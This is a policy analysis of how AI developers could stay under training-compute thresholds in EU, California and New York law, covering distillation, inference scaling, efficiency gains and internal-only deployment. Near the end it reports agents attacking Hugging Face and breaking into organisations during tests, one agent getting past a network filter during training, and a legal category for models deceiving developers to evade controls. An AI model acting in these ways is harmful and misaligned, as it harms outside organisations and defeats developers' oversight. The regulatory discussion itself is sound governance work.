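In the best-known dispute, which MultiState mentions, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. The accusation does not show how much of DeepSeek's ability came from those models, and a count of DeepSeek's training compute would not show it either. Orca's developers, by contrast, made their use of GPT-4 public from the start by naming it in the title of their paper.

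Copying a model's behaviour this way need not be expensive. At $5 per million tokens, the trillion tokens in the example would cost $5 million, compared with about $34 million of compute for the teacher.

A company that trains both the teacher and the student has all the facts and could easily declare the link. A developer that pays to use another company's model as the teacher knows which outputs it trained on, but not how much compute went into training the teacher. The teacher's owner knows the compute and can see who requested a trillion tokens, but not what the customer did with them. A customer can also hide how many tokens it requested by spreading its requests over thousands of accounts.

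The student's developer is therefore the only party that could reliably declare the link to the teacher, and the natural place to do so is the summary of training content that every EU provider must publish. The developer would only have to name the teacher, and the Commission could look up the teacher's compute in its notice. But a company that broke its supplier's terms would be admitting the breach in public, so a duty to declare would mostly produce information about authorised distillation.

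In other cases, a regulator would depend on complaints from the teacher's owner. The Commission can also demand information and evaluate a model itself. If a student with a reported 7 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute performs like the most advanced models, the Commission can designate it based on its capabilities without proving where they came from.

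## Capability gained without more training compute

Distillation lowers a model's training compute count because part of the computation goes into training another model. A developer can also make a model more capable without a teacher model, and with little or no computation that a regulator would count. It can use more computation each time someone runs the model, build better software around it, or find a training method that gets more capability from each operation.

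### More computation per answer

Running a finished model is called inference, and each token the model writes takes one pass through the network. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates that a pass takes roughly the square root of the model's training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and takes about 3 × 10^11 per pass. A developer can get better answers by using more passes, either by having the model reason at length before it replies or by generating many answers and keeping the best.

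These passes do not change the model's parameters, and most happen after release, so the EU total leaves them out. California counts only compute used for training and later modifications.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much training compute extra inference can replace. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Kind of task | Extra compute per use | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
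| Most language tasks that need no particular facts or narrow skills | 1–2 orders of magnitude | About 1 |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 2–3 | About 2 |
| Tasks where a computer can check answers cheaply and failed attempts cost little | 5–6 | 3–4 |

In the first row, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and given 10 to 100 times the usual compute per answer would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Only the second model needs a notice in Europe.

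The rates come from fitting curves to a small set of experiments. For the board game Hex, the two researchers trained players of different sizes and let them search through different numbers of future positions. Among the weaker players, roughly 40 times more search made up for ten times less training. For programming, they used published results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs and submits a few. About 28 times more compute per problem made up for ten times less training. The second row depends on combining techniques, and they had data on a combination only for Hex.

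They had little confidence in the third row because it extends a curve over twice the range of the data, and because extra attempts eventually stopped helping on an easier set of mathematics problems. They also could not quantify the effect of chain-of-thought reasoning, the technique behind the reasoning models that arrived a year later.

Pistillo and Villalobos reuse the second and third rows, but they present the second as the usual rate, while the original study limits it to certain tasks. They propose converting extra inference compute into equivalent training compute. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses 10^11 FLOP per request, and its developer raises this to 10^15. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, equivalent to two orders of magnitude of training compute, and so count the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. The increase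 is actually four orders of magnitude, and the example works as they intended if the developer raises inference to 10^14 FLOP instead.

### What later work found

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2025), makes the threat to thresholds look larger. It suggests that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. A 10,000-fold increase would then make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with almost 10^27. Ord adds that many techniques reach a point beyond which more compute per answer achieves nothing, but that developers were quickly pushing that point back. OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

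Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked this against public benchmark results and estimates of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but those two figures differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in compute could be smaller, because under the square-root rule the smaller model uses about a third as much compute per token. Generating 14 times the tokens would then take only four or five times the compute.

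Scores levelled off as models used more tokens in every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, though on most benchmarks newer models levelled off at higher token counts. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. Both findings count against Ord's example. But the data are thin, and most of the training figures for closed models are outsiders' estimates. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, the technique with the highest rates in the earlier study.

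Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute, an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and scored higher at every reasoning setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one, but on tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more per token. On harder tasks, the ones a safety regulator would worry about most, extra inference seems to be a poorer substitute for training compute.

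Even if the exchange rate were exact, Ord objects that counting inference would make a threshold depend on how somebody uses a model, whereas the present thresholds regulate the model itself as a dangerous object. If a provider sells a model at 10^11 FLOP per request and one customer runs it at 10^14, that customer's use would put the model over the threshold, and the provider might never find out. Ord suggests instead a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models that have had the post-training needed to benefit from heavy inference. If most new language models get that training, this comes close to lowering the threshold for everyone.

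### Software around the model

The same model can do much more inside scaffolding, a program that lets it run code, search the web, keep notes and try again after an error. Ansari argues in *Beyond Training* (2026) that such a system's ability lies as much in the scaffolding as in the model.

Writing the software takes no training compute, so it adds nothing to the total under any of these laws. If the developer also trains the model to use the tools, that training counts. Pistillo and Villalobos list scaffolding among the techniques they did not estimate. Its benefit would be hard to convert into an equivalent amount of training compute, because a program that helps a model fix software may not help it with chemistry.

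The European Commission treats tools as relevant to capability, but its advice to describe them applies only to providers contesting a classification, whose models are already over the threshold. A provider whose model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, can release much better tools for it without having to tell anyone.

### Better training methods

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. At the high end, it would take 2.8 × 10^21, well below the EU's indicative threshold for general-purpose models. Because the range is so wide, these estimates don't settle how long a fixed threshold will last.

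The research behind these gains also takes compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers have to run experiments to develop and test new algorithms. The European Commission does not count exploratory research that leads to more efficient training toward a model's total. A developer could spend 3 × 10^25 FLOP finding a method that cuts its next model's training compute from 2 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and only the 8 × 10^24 would count.

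According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it, but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Earlier versions of GPT each took far more compute than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that on this trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training.

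Epoch attributes this to OpenAI's focus on reasoning training. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training. The new methods let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's example, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training spending stays at $2 million. Epoch warns that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

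With those proportions, a hypothetical developer could replace a model that used 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and 10^24 of post-training with one that used 10^25 and 10^24 and performed equally well. Total training compute would fall from 1.01 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Both models would need a notice in Europe, but only the first would be a frontier model in California.

Epoch's comparison counts only the final training run, so the legal totals could differ. Private synthetic data would raise GPT-5's European total, and Epoch asks whether a larger model's compute should count when that model generates data for a smaller one. Epoch also thinks that GPT-5 took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

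Epoch expected the dip to be temporary because post-training compute was growing too fast to stay a small share of the total for much more than a year. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so an estimate of its training compute would test the prediction.

### Growing a trained model into a larger one

Model expansion saves compute by reusing weights. The developer trains a small network, copies its parameters into part of a larger one, and then trains the larger network. The new parts start untrained, but the larger network learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch.

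Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute. One method saved 45% on BERT-Base and 23% on GPT2-Medium, both small language models by current standards. Another saved 76% on DeiT-B, an image-recognition model, and 39% on BERT-Base. It is unknown whether the savings would be as large for a model thousands of times larger.

Expansion might help a developer stay below a threshold in two ways, and the EU rule on reused weights prevents only one of them. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, enlarges it and trains the result with another 7 × 10^24. Neither stage alone reaches 10^25. The EU rule explicitly covers weight initialisation, which is how expansion begins, so both stages count and the total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The small model's training belongs in the count because it makes the larger one learn faster.

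The rule does not adjust for the compute that expansion saves. If a model would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch and expansion halves that, the developer reaches the same performance with 8 × 10^24, including the small model's training, and does not have to give notice. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the European threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest saving. The lower figure would cover too many models. With the 39% saving measured on BERT-Base, a model expanded with 2 × 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to one trained from scratch with only 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the ordinary threshold.

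### Does training compute still track capability?

Critics of thresholds argue that such techniques have broken the link between training compute and danger. According to Ansari's summary of *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker holds that risk does not rise steadily with training compute and that thresholds ignore what happens after training. Wachter objects that a fixed threshold rewards developers for optimising until they are under it.

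The main reply comes from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). As Ord describes their argument, a threshold lets regulators pick out the few models that might be dangerous and leave the rest alone. Other checks then determine which of those few are dangerous. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden is small because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

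Hooker's case has become partly stronger since 2024. GPT-5 is a prominent example of a better model trained with less compute, and Ansari now calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". But in Ruiloba Portilla's data, more training compute is still associated with higher scores at every level of inference. These findings are consistent if training compute ranks models fairly well at any one time while the capability developers can get from a given amount of it keeps rising. In that case, a compute threshold can identify the leading models at a given time, but not a fixed level of danger.

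Much of the dispute is therefore about what a threshold is for. *The Closing Window* focuses on models dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and concludes that the threshold must fall as training gets cheaper. The European Commission instead compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time. On that approach, better methods are no reason to lower the threshold, and it may even need to rise if the leading models also use more compute.

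Wachter's prediction has less evidence to support it, since there is no documented case of a developer optimising to stay under a compute threshold. But doing so has become easier. A developer that can cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance has far more room under the threshold than one that has to accept a weaker model.

The argument for using training compute as a first filter has held up best, provided that regulators have another way to reach the models it misses. The EU can designate a capable model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, but California has no way to reach one below 10^26. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) would include inference in any measure of performance. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add rules on use. Of the 20 mechanisms Ansari reviews for such rules, 15 rely on technology already in commercial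 use, but none is adequate against a state-level operator that runs the model itself.

### Telling progress from deliberate shifting

Epoch does not mention a regulatory motive in its account of GPT-5. Epoch says OpenAI got better returns from post-training, was short of time and experimental compute, and faced a rival whose models were better at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as "a big disaster". GPT-5 was ordinary progress by the test of whether the developer would have acted differently without a threshold.

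When a developer's motives are hidden, the compute each option requires offers some evidence of them. Villalobos and Atkinson calculate that if 300 million people each asked a model the size of GPT-3 one question a day, a year of answers would take about ten times the compute used to train it. Suppose a developer has a small model and wants the performance of one trained with ten times as much compute. The table gives compute in multiples of the small model's training compute, assuming the larger model uses about three times as much per answer.

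| Option | Training | Total with a year's use by 300 million people | Total with a year's use by 300,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the larger model | 10 | 42 | 10 |
| Small model, 10 times the compute on every answer | 1 | 101 | 1.1 |
| Small model, 100 times the compute on every answer | 1 | 1,001 | 2 |
| Small model, 100 times the compute on one answer in a hundred | 1 | 21 | 1 |

A company that gives 300 million users the second or third option is using between two and 24 times the compute it needs to. One possible reason is to avoid the threshold. Another is that the company could not get enough chips in one place for a large training run. Ord notes that inference is much easier to spread over many sites.

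For the other choices, cost is not evidence of a developer's motive. Using extra compute only on the hardest one percent of questions costs less than training the larger model, although the other 99 percent of answers do not improve. With few users, such as a company's own researchers, heavy inference on a small model is cheaper regardless of the law.

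## What counts as deploying a model, and models used only inside the company

Some models are used only by the staff of the company that trained them. If a law's duties begin at release, a developer can train a model far above the compute threshold, use it every day, and declare little or nothing. How much of the law the developer avoids depends on what that law counts as release.

In the EU, the triggering act is placing a model on the market, which happens when someone first supplies it in the course of business for use or distribution there, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's examples include offering access through an online interface, a public download, a copy on a customer's own machines or a chatbot in a phone app. They also include a model that its developer uses only in-house, if that use is essential to something the company supplies to others or affects the rights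 of people in the EU.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". The exclusion therefore ends when the model is placed on the market. If internal use counts as placing it on the market, the exclusion ends when internal use begins.

California's trigger is narrower. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access does not count if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Use by the developer's own staff does not count either, even if it is essential to the company's products.

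New York copied this definition word for word, but its RAISE Act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The Act does not define "operating", but the word naturally describes staff in Manhattan using an unreleased model that their employer trained in Texas. That use brings the model within the Act, though each duty still has its own trigger.

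### Duties that start at training and duties that start at release

| Duty | Who has it | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice to the Commission | Provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP | When the provider can foresee passing the threshold, often before training |
| EU assessment and reduction of systemic risk | The same provider | With the large pre-training run, and for the rest of the model's life |
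| EU documentation and summary of training content | Provider of any general-purpose model | When the model goes on the market |
| Incident reports, California and New York | Every frontier developer | When training starts |
| Published safety framework, California and New York | Large frontier developers | When training starts |
| Summaries of risk from internal use, California and New York | Large frontier developers | Once the developer has assessed that risk |
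| Transparency report, California and New York | Every frontier developer | Before or at first deployment |
| New York disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |

The New York duties apply from January 2027. SB 53 focuses less on the period before release than its predecessor, SB 1047, did. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the legislature dropped SB 1047's requirements for developers to have safety protocols and a shutdown capability in place before training, and concentrated on deployment.

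The largest gap in the two states is for companies with modest revenue. The start-up from an earlier example has $20 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its revenue exempts it from the heavier duties, and if it keeps the model for its own use, it owes no transparency report. It must still report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But unless it had an incident to report, neither state would learn of the model, even at three times the threshold.

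A company could even dispute its duty to report incidents while a model is still being trained. Suppose something goes wrong when a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations has reached 6 × 10^25. The company is already a frontier developer because of the computing power it intends to use, but it could argue that the model "was trained" with less than 10^26 operations, and SB 53 only encourages reports about models below that threshold. The better reading is that the planned total counts, since the law's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started to train "a frontier model", which implies that a model can be one before its training is finished.

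Europe's early notice requirement applies only to providers, meaning those who place a model on the market. A company that trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and has no plan to release it can argue that it is not a provider yet. If it changes its mind a year later, the Commission would presumably expect a notice within two weeks of that decision, but a year of risk assessment would have been missed. Few companies could honestly say they had no plan to release such a model, and budgets or investor presentations that forecast revenue from it would contradict them.

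### Does the AI Act cover a model that never leaves the company?

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a study for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes whether the Act covers models used only inside the company as an open question. It presents arguments on both sides and favours coverage in most cases.

The developer's best argument comes from Article 2, which applies the Act to anyone who places AI systems on the market, puts them into service, or places general-purpose models on the market. Putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The legislators mentioned own use for systems but not for models, so a model that stays inside the company appears to fall outside the Act.

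Pistillo answers that staff use a system, meaning the model together with an interface, tools and permissions, rather than bare parameters. Under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles), a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Leaving internal models out would also be strange, because the Act would cover an internal system built on a narrow model but not one built on the company's most capable model.

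A developer could reply that a recital cannot add a trigger that the articles omit. EU courts use recitals to interpret a rule but do not let them override it. Pistillo relies on that principle to reject a different recital, which seems to exempt more research than the articles do. The recital on integration is compatible with the principle if it only explains what "placing on the market" means. I think a court would probably accept that reading, but nobody has tested it.

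The same recital exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. This may not help the largest developers much, because the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds a third condition, that the model must not pose systemic risk. Under that condition, a company whose Dublin engineers use an assistant built on a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have to notify, even if they used it only to tidy up meeting notes. The Commission's 2025 guidelines mention essential processes and people's rights in their list of examples, but not systemic risk. The list is not exhaustive, so a developer that read the omission as a change of policy would be taking a risk.

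Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service. The exemption doesn't cover work that staff do with the finished system, but a company could easily present that work as testing. For example, it could give an assistant to 2,000 employees for six months and call it a test because they can report faults.

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company built specifically for scientific research and uses for nothing else, so a general model that also drafts emails does not qualify. To separate scientific from product-oriented research, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research as work on developing or scaling up a product. By analogy, a model trained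 with a deliberate flaw so that researchers can study it would be exempt, but a model that finds better ways to use the company's chips would not.

Pistillo concedes that the analogy is loose. Some pure science projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and a method discovered in basic research may end up in the next commercial model. Cost limits abuse of this exemption more than its wording does. At $2 per H100-hour, training a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $45 million, a lot to spend on something the company is allowed to use only for science.

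### Products and results that depend on an unreleased model

Suppose a company's staff use an unreleased model to write the code of an app that it sells in Paris. The Commission's test is whether the internal process is essential for providing the product. Writing the code is essential, since there is no app without it. The model itself only has to be used in that process, because the word "essential" describes the process in the Commission's text. The company therefore could not rely on the objection that its engineers could write the code themselves. That objection is also hard to make at today's levels of use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May.

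If all the engineers are in San Francisco, the company can also argue that it has not put anything into service "in the Union". Pistillo notes that the meaning of those words is unclear, and that the Act also applies to AI systems whose output is used in the Union. The app's code could count as such output, but that provision concerns systems, so it would not by itself settle which duties apply to the model. The same difficulty arises when a company runs an unreleased teacher model to produce training data for a student model sold in Europe. Under California law, neither company has deployed its internal model, because no third party can use it.

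Sorting content for users is a clearer case in Europe. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's plan for xAI's Grok to "literally read every post and watch every video" to match users with content. Grok is a public model, but a company could do this with one it never released. The sorting would be essential to the service and could affect users' rights, so the Commission would treat the model as on the market. Under SB 53, the model may not count as deployed, because users receive posts rather than access to the model.

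Publishing results is harder to classify. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model that it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Readers can use the proofs but not the model, so in California this is not deployment. In Europe the manuscripts would matter if they were a product or service to which the model's work was essential. Giving them away does not rule that out, but free research papers are a weak example of a commercial activity. The scientific exemption covers a model and its output only if the developer built the model specifically for science. If staff also use the model to write software, the classification depends on that use, whatever the status of the manuscripts. OpenAI may have notified the Commission anyway because it plans a later release.

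Suppose clients pay a company to answer their questions. An employee puts the questions to the company's unreleased model, and the clients get a written report. This service depends on the model, so it meets the European test. In California, the company can argue that its clients receive only a consultant's report and never receive the model for use. If the employee only copies questions in and answers out, the Attorney General could reply that the clients are using the model through the employee. SB 53 does not specify how much the employee has to contribute.

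### Previews for selected customers

Under SB 53, a company that opens a model to ten paying customers has deployed it, because giving access to one third party is enough. The transparency report is due by the time the first customer gets access, even if the company calls the release a preview.

The exception for development and evaluation gives developers more leeway. If the company hires a laboratory to test the model for dangerous abilities, that is evaluation. If 40 companies use the model in their own businesses for three months and fill in two questionnaires, evaluation is hardly the primary purpose. Cases in between depend on whose purpose counts, which the law does not specify. The developer may want feedback while its customers want the work done. Payment, the volume of requests and limits on commercial use would all be evidence of the primary purpose.

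SB 53 does not define "third party" either. A parent company could give its model to subsidiaries with 50,000 employees and argue that they are not third parties because they are part of the same business. The law defines affiliates but uses the term only to add up revenue, so the definition does not settle whether this argument is right.

The EU sets no minimum number of customers for a model to count as placed on the market, and its list of examples has no separate category for previews. Supplying a model to a single business in Lyon for ordinary use would be enough. A preview limited to American customers would not count unless one of them built the model into something sold in the EU.

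### Withholding a model from Europe

Even if a developer doesn't offer a model in the EU, a product built on it may still be sold there. Paragraphs 58 and 59 of the European Commission's guidelines cover this case. Suppose an American company licenses a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP to a software firm in Seoul, which builds it into an office program and sells the program in Spain. The model counts as placed on the EU market when the program goes on sale there. The American company is the provider and must notify the Commission, even though it never dealt with a European customer.

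The developer can avoid being treated as the provider by excluding distribution and use of the model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. The Korean firm then becomes the provider and is formally responsible for declaring the model. But the firm may not know how much compute the developer used to train it, and it cannot assess the risks of a model that it reaches only through an online interface.

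The Korean firm could also dispute that it is a provider. Under the Act, a provider must have developed the model or had it developed, and the firm only licensed a finished one. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a court could agree, and the exclusion might then leave the model with no provider. The Commission would have a stronger position if the two companies belonged to the same group, or if the American company knew about the Spanish sales and kept collecting its fees, because the exclusion would then exist only in the contract.

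Excluding Europe from a model's release does not help a company that builds its model into its own product and sells that product in Europe. The Commission treats the company as having placed the model on the market.

### Why internal use matters

Companies often give their own staff a less restricted model than the one they sell. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request and use in research. An internal system may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Outsiders learn about a released model from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, who cannot see an internal one.

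A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Pistillo notes from GPT-4's documentation that OpenAI's staff had the model for six months before its public release. Both papers also stress that companies use their best models to build the next ones, so choices made inside the company affect what the public gets later.

Developers' own figures suggest that internal use of models for AI research is growing quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure is rough because humans still supervise the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. When Kwon and Casper wrote in January, OpenAI's automated "research intern" was still a goal for September. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that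 it had reached this goal, by its own measurements, with a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Models have also caused harm outside the company before or apart from any release. OpenAI concluded in July 2026 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September an agent in one of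 OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

All of these happened during testing or training, so a transparency report published at release would come too late to cover them. The state rules on incidents might not cover them either. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that hurt nobody would count only if it fit the fourth kind, which would depend on what the model did to its developer's monitoring.

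### What California and New York learn about internal use

The two states' main source of information is the periodic summary that each large frontier developer sends them, covering any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models.

The duty is to summarise assessments, so it depends on the developer making them. SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it assesses risk from internal use, and to follow the framework. But the developer writes the framework and decides in it when to review the risks of using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define the word. A developer could count five hundred researchers consulting a model a few times a day as extensive use, or it could reserve the term for thousands of automated agents running around the clock.

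A summary does not have to name the model, state its training compute or describe what staff use it for. It can leave out the test data behind its conclusions, and Kwon and Casper found no independent check on its accuracy. It covers only catastrophic risk, so making biased decisions about employees would not be a reason for a model to appear in it.

A developer in California can make the summaries even less useful by replacing the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one. Suppose it tells the state that it will report every six months, in January and July. Staff start using a new model on 1 February, and the company releases it on 15 June. The state would get its first summary covering the model in July, a month after the release. To object, California would have to argue that the schedule was unreasonable. New York's version lets the developer request another schedule, but the new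 office has to agree to it.

Both states keep the summaries confidential. The New York State Senate's text lets the office pass them to other government bodies and directs it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. The office's yearly report may also include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. In California, SB 53 authorises officials to pass on reports of incidents and whistleblowers' complaints, but that passage doesn't mention the summaries, and the Office of Emergency Services' yearly report covers only incidents. A California legislator could therefore read every public document produced under SB 53 without learning which companies had filed a summary.

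New York's disclosure statement fills part of that gap, because the office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed one. A large developer that trains or uses a frontier model in the state without a current statement risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. But the statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, not its models, so a company with a released model would file the same statement whether or not it also had internal ones.

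### Should developers have to declare models before release?

In an earlier example, a developer decides on 1 March to train a large model and begins on 1 May. Suppose the model takes 2 × 10^26 operations, staff use it from August, and the company releases it the following February. The Commission should have a notice by 15 March. California's transparency report is due almost eleven months later, in February, and the public learns about the model only then.

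Kwon and Casper compare this with other dangerous industries. American nuclear regulators have inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols before they test on people. Regulators in those fields get information while the risks are least understood, whereas AI regulators mostly get it at release. Nuclear plants and drug trials also need permission, and nobody here proposes that a notice should work as a licence, so the comparison applies mainly to timing. If an internal model can break into another company's systems, the authorities need to know about it before it is released.

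Powers to investigate are also of little use if officials don't know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper examine the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 that would let officials demand code, data and model parameters. The bill's enforcement provisions apply only when a developer releases a system externally.

Developers can object that an early notice gives away trade secrets. Competitors could learn much about the next flagship model from the size and date of a planned training run, and the description of how the company estimated its compute might reveal its methods. Confidential filing reduces most of this risk. The European notice already goes through a secure platform, and California exempts internal-use summaries from its public records law. Officials can still leak, so it is sensible for regulators to request only the detail they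 need. For example, a compute estimate rounded to two significant figures reveals much less than a description of the training method.

The objection about burden has some force against a duty to assess risk, but much less against a duty only to give notice. A company has to estimate compute anyway before it reserves its chips, and few companies train models this large. Assessing every internal version would be more burdensome, because a developer may change a model every week, and Kwon and Casper observe that internal models lack the natural breaks that public releases provide. A rule could require a new assessment only after a set amount of further training or when tests show a marked gain in a dangerous ability.

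If developers had to declare models before training, a regulator would receive some notices about models that were never finished, because some runs fail. Developers also cannot say at that stage what a model will be able to do. This is a good reason not to demand test results at the start, but developers can report planned compute without them. The EU already takes notices before training and lets providers who want to contest the classification submit forecasts in place of results. Developers could report a model's abilities later, when their staff start using it for real work.

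That second step would bring back the argument over when testing ends and use begins. The start of a large training run is easier to date because the run leaves bookings, invoices and logs. A notice at that point would cover the model whether the company later sold it, studied it or kept it for its own engineers.

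## How definitions and enforcement could leave less room for avoidance

A notice filed before training would still rely on the developer's own calculation, under definitions that leave it some choice. Lawmakers could narrow that choice by changing how compute is counted, collecting information about models below the threshold, or adding a trigger that does not depend on compute. Most of these options would also create a new boundary that developers could try to avoid crossing.

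### Counting everything that contributed

The European Commission's general rule, that providers count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, already protects well against splitting. A developer cannot lower its total by pausing, using several data centres or resuming from a checkpoint, because the rule does not refer to runs. It also covers techniques invented after the Commission wrote it. California could adopt the same rule in one sentence. The model that took 8.5 × 10^25 operations to train and another 2.5 × 10^25 to generate its private data would then clearly be a frontier model.

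The rule needs a limit on what counts, though, because almost everything a laboratory does contributes to its next model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, uses it to write data for a second model of 3 × 10^25, and distils the second into a student with 7 × 10^24. Without any exclusions, the student's total would be at least 4.7 × 10^25, and all of it would count toward the next model. Within a few years, every model from an established company, however small, would exceed any threshold. The Commission therefore has to exclude some compute, and much of the room for avoidance comes from those exclusions.

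The Commission could narrow some exclusions. It could limit the one for public synthetic data to text that the developer neither generated nor paid for. It could also say whether discarded branches count toward the threshold, and confirm that updates to the main model's parameters count even when a developer calls them reward-model training. The Commission could do all of this in the guidelines, without a change to the AI Act. Developers that publish useful datasets would lose a small advantage, which seems acceptable.

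### Records, and reports from below the threshold

In the EU, a provider whose model is below 10^25 FLOP does not have to file a notice, but it must keep technical documentation that includes the computational resources used, and show it to the AI Office on request. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty if they meet conditions on licensing, payment and public parameters, unless the model poses systemic risk. An open model just under the threshold can therefore have less documentation than any other large model, even though its exemption depends on the compute total that the documentation would have recorded. Under the guidelines, every provider should write down the assumptions behind its estimate, but the guidelines are not binding.

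Officials can also check little from a single figure. Suppose a developer's chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 operations for a project, but it counts only 9 × 10^24, leaving out 3 × 10^24 for recomputation, 2 × 10^24 for a dataset it published and 10^24 for a reward model. An official who sees only the final count has little reason to question it, but one who also sees the three deductions can ask when the developer published the dataset and whether it deducted the recomputation twice.

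A duty to list the exclusions would stop a developer from settling a doubtful question in its own favour without telling anyone, though it would not change what counts. It would add little work, since the developer needs these numbers to calculate its total. California does not require developers to report even the total, but they could file it confidentially, as they already do with their summaries of risk from internal use.

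The regulator could get the same information automatically if developers had to report models well below the threshold. Reporting that started at 7 × 10^24 FLOP would cover every model whose true total might exceed 10^25 within the Commission's 30% margin, and every open model that another company could take past 10^25 with less than a third more compute. Starting at 10^24 would add most large distilled models and the small models that rely on heavy inference.

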